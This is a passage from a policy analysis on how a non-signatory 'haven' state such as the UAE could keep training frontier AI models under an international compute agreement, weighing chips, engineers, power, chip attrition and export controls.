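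Havens would keep getting chips if an important supplier stayed outside the agreement or if members enforced it badly. A Gulf haven in this position could have a 10^26 cluster running within a year. Hiring and training a team would take longer, so talent would be the tightest limit, and the team's ten or so leaders would be the hardest to find.

Extra chips would make up for some of the missing skill, and the talent shortage would probably ease after the first couple of years, as staff gained experience and the cluster attracted other engineers. A training run of 10^27 FLOP or more would also need at least half a gigawatt of power. An oil state could supply that, but building the capacity might take several years if its grid had no spare capacity.

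### A haven cut off with a stock of chips

Suppose instead that members stopped all sales on the day an agreement took effect, and that the UAE by then held only G42's 35,000 Blackwell chips. Those chips would have the computing power of about 87,500 H100s. They could complete a 10^26 run in about a month, and the haven could keep training beyond that.

If it let one run continue for a year without interruption, the run would reach 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. With the 80% goodput that Meta's redesigned software achieved, a 10^27 run would take nearly 14 months. Epoch AI doubts that commercial developers will ever train for more than a year, because they would miss out on better methods discovered in the meantime. A haven would face less of that pressure if an agreement had frozen AI development elsewhere.

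In this case, chips would limit the size of the largest training run the haven could do in a given time. Engineers would be no less important, because with the number of chips fixed, better engineering would be the haven's main way to get more out of them. If its researchers matched the historical rate of improvement, cutting the operations needed for the same result to a third each year, then after two years the same chips could do the work of nine times as many. They would probably fall well short of that, because the historical rate came from the whole field working with far more chips, and a haven's experiments would compete with its training runs for the same machines.

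The haven's stock of chips would also shrink. If 5% of the chips failed for good each year and the haven could not replace them, about 77% would be left after five years. The haven would have to do its own repairs, because Nvidia would no longer send parts or engineers.

It is uncertain how many chips the UAE could use as a haven, because much of the computing power planned for Abu Dhabi will belong to American companies or run under contracts with them. The UAE could seize chips on its territory, but their owners might wipe the software first, and seizure would end any hope of normal relations with the United States. Members drafting an agreement would have good reason to settle who holds which chips in the Gulf before it took effect, since each month of deliveries until then would add to what a haven could do afterwards.

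### A haven that only wants to pass 10^24 FLOP

A Gulf haven that wanted only to exceed the MIRI draft's limit would have enough talent, chips and power. It would need 320 H100s in 40 servers, half a megawatt of power, and 15 or 20 people. G42's allowance covers more than 250 times that many chips, and the engineers at TII and MBZUAI have already trained larger models.

Chips would be the first limit for a poorer state with no stock of them. But to enforce that limit, members would have to intercept a $10 million consignment, which a smuggler could split into a few shipments, and the state might instead rent the same computing power abroad. Staff would also be a weak obstacle, because at least hundreds of people have trained models of this size, and some of them live in countries that might not sign.

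The main limit on a haven of this kind would be how little it stood to gain, at least until algorithms improved. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than ten million in 2026. If a haven's researchers could sustain even part of that progress, the smallest haven would eventually become a serious one, and members would have no large cluster to look for.

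### Engineers follow chips

Talent, chips and power also affect one another. A bigger cluster makes each good engineer more valuable, so its owner can pay more, and it lets researchers try ideas they could not test elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI export controls to the American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s, which failed partly because the knowledge spread. They expect AI experts to undermine export controls over time by moving to the countries with the greatest rewards and the most powerful infrastructure.

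If they are right, a ban on chip sales would also weaken a haven's recruiting, because few frontier engineers would leave home to share a few thousand ageing chips. Controls on engineers would have no comparable effect on chips, since a haven that could hire nobody would still own the chips it had bought. Members that could strictly enforce only one set of controls would do better to choose chip controls.

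For the same reason, a haven's existing stock of chips is more dangerous. A haven with 35,000 Blackwell chips could offer an engineer more than 200 times the computing power that the MIRI draft would allow for a training run in a member state. Even if members cut off the haven's supply, the chips it already had might draw engineers away from member states.

Having good engineers does not secure access to chips in the same way, because governments decide who may buy chips, mostly for reasons other than who can use them best. Abu Dhabi won that access by investing in American data centres and turning away from China. Moonshot's engineers have trained some of the best open-weight models in the world, but American rules still restrict the chips they can buy.
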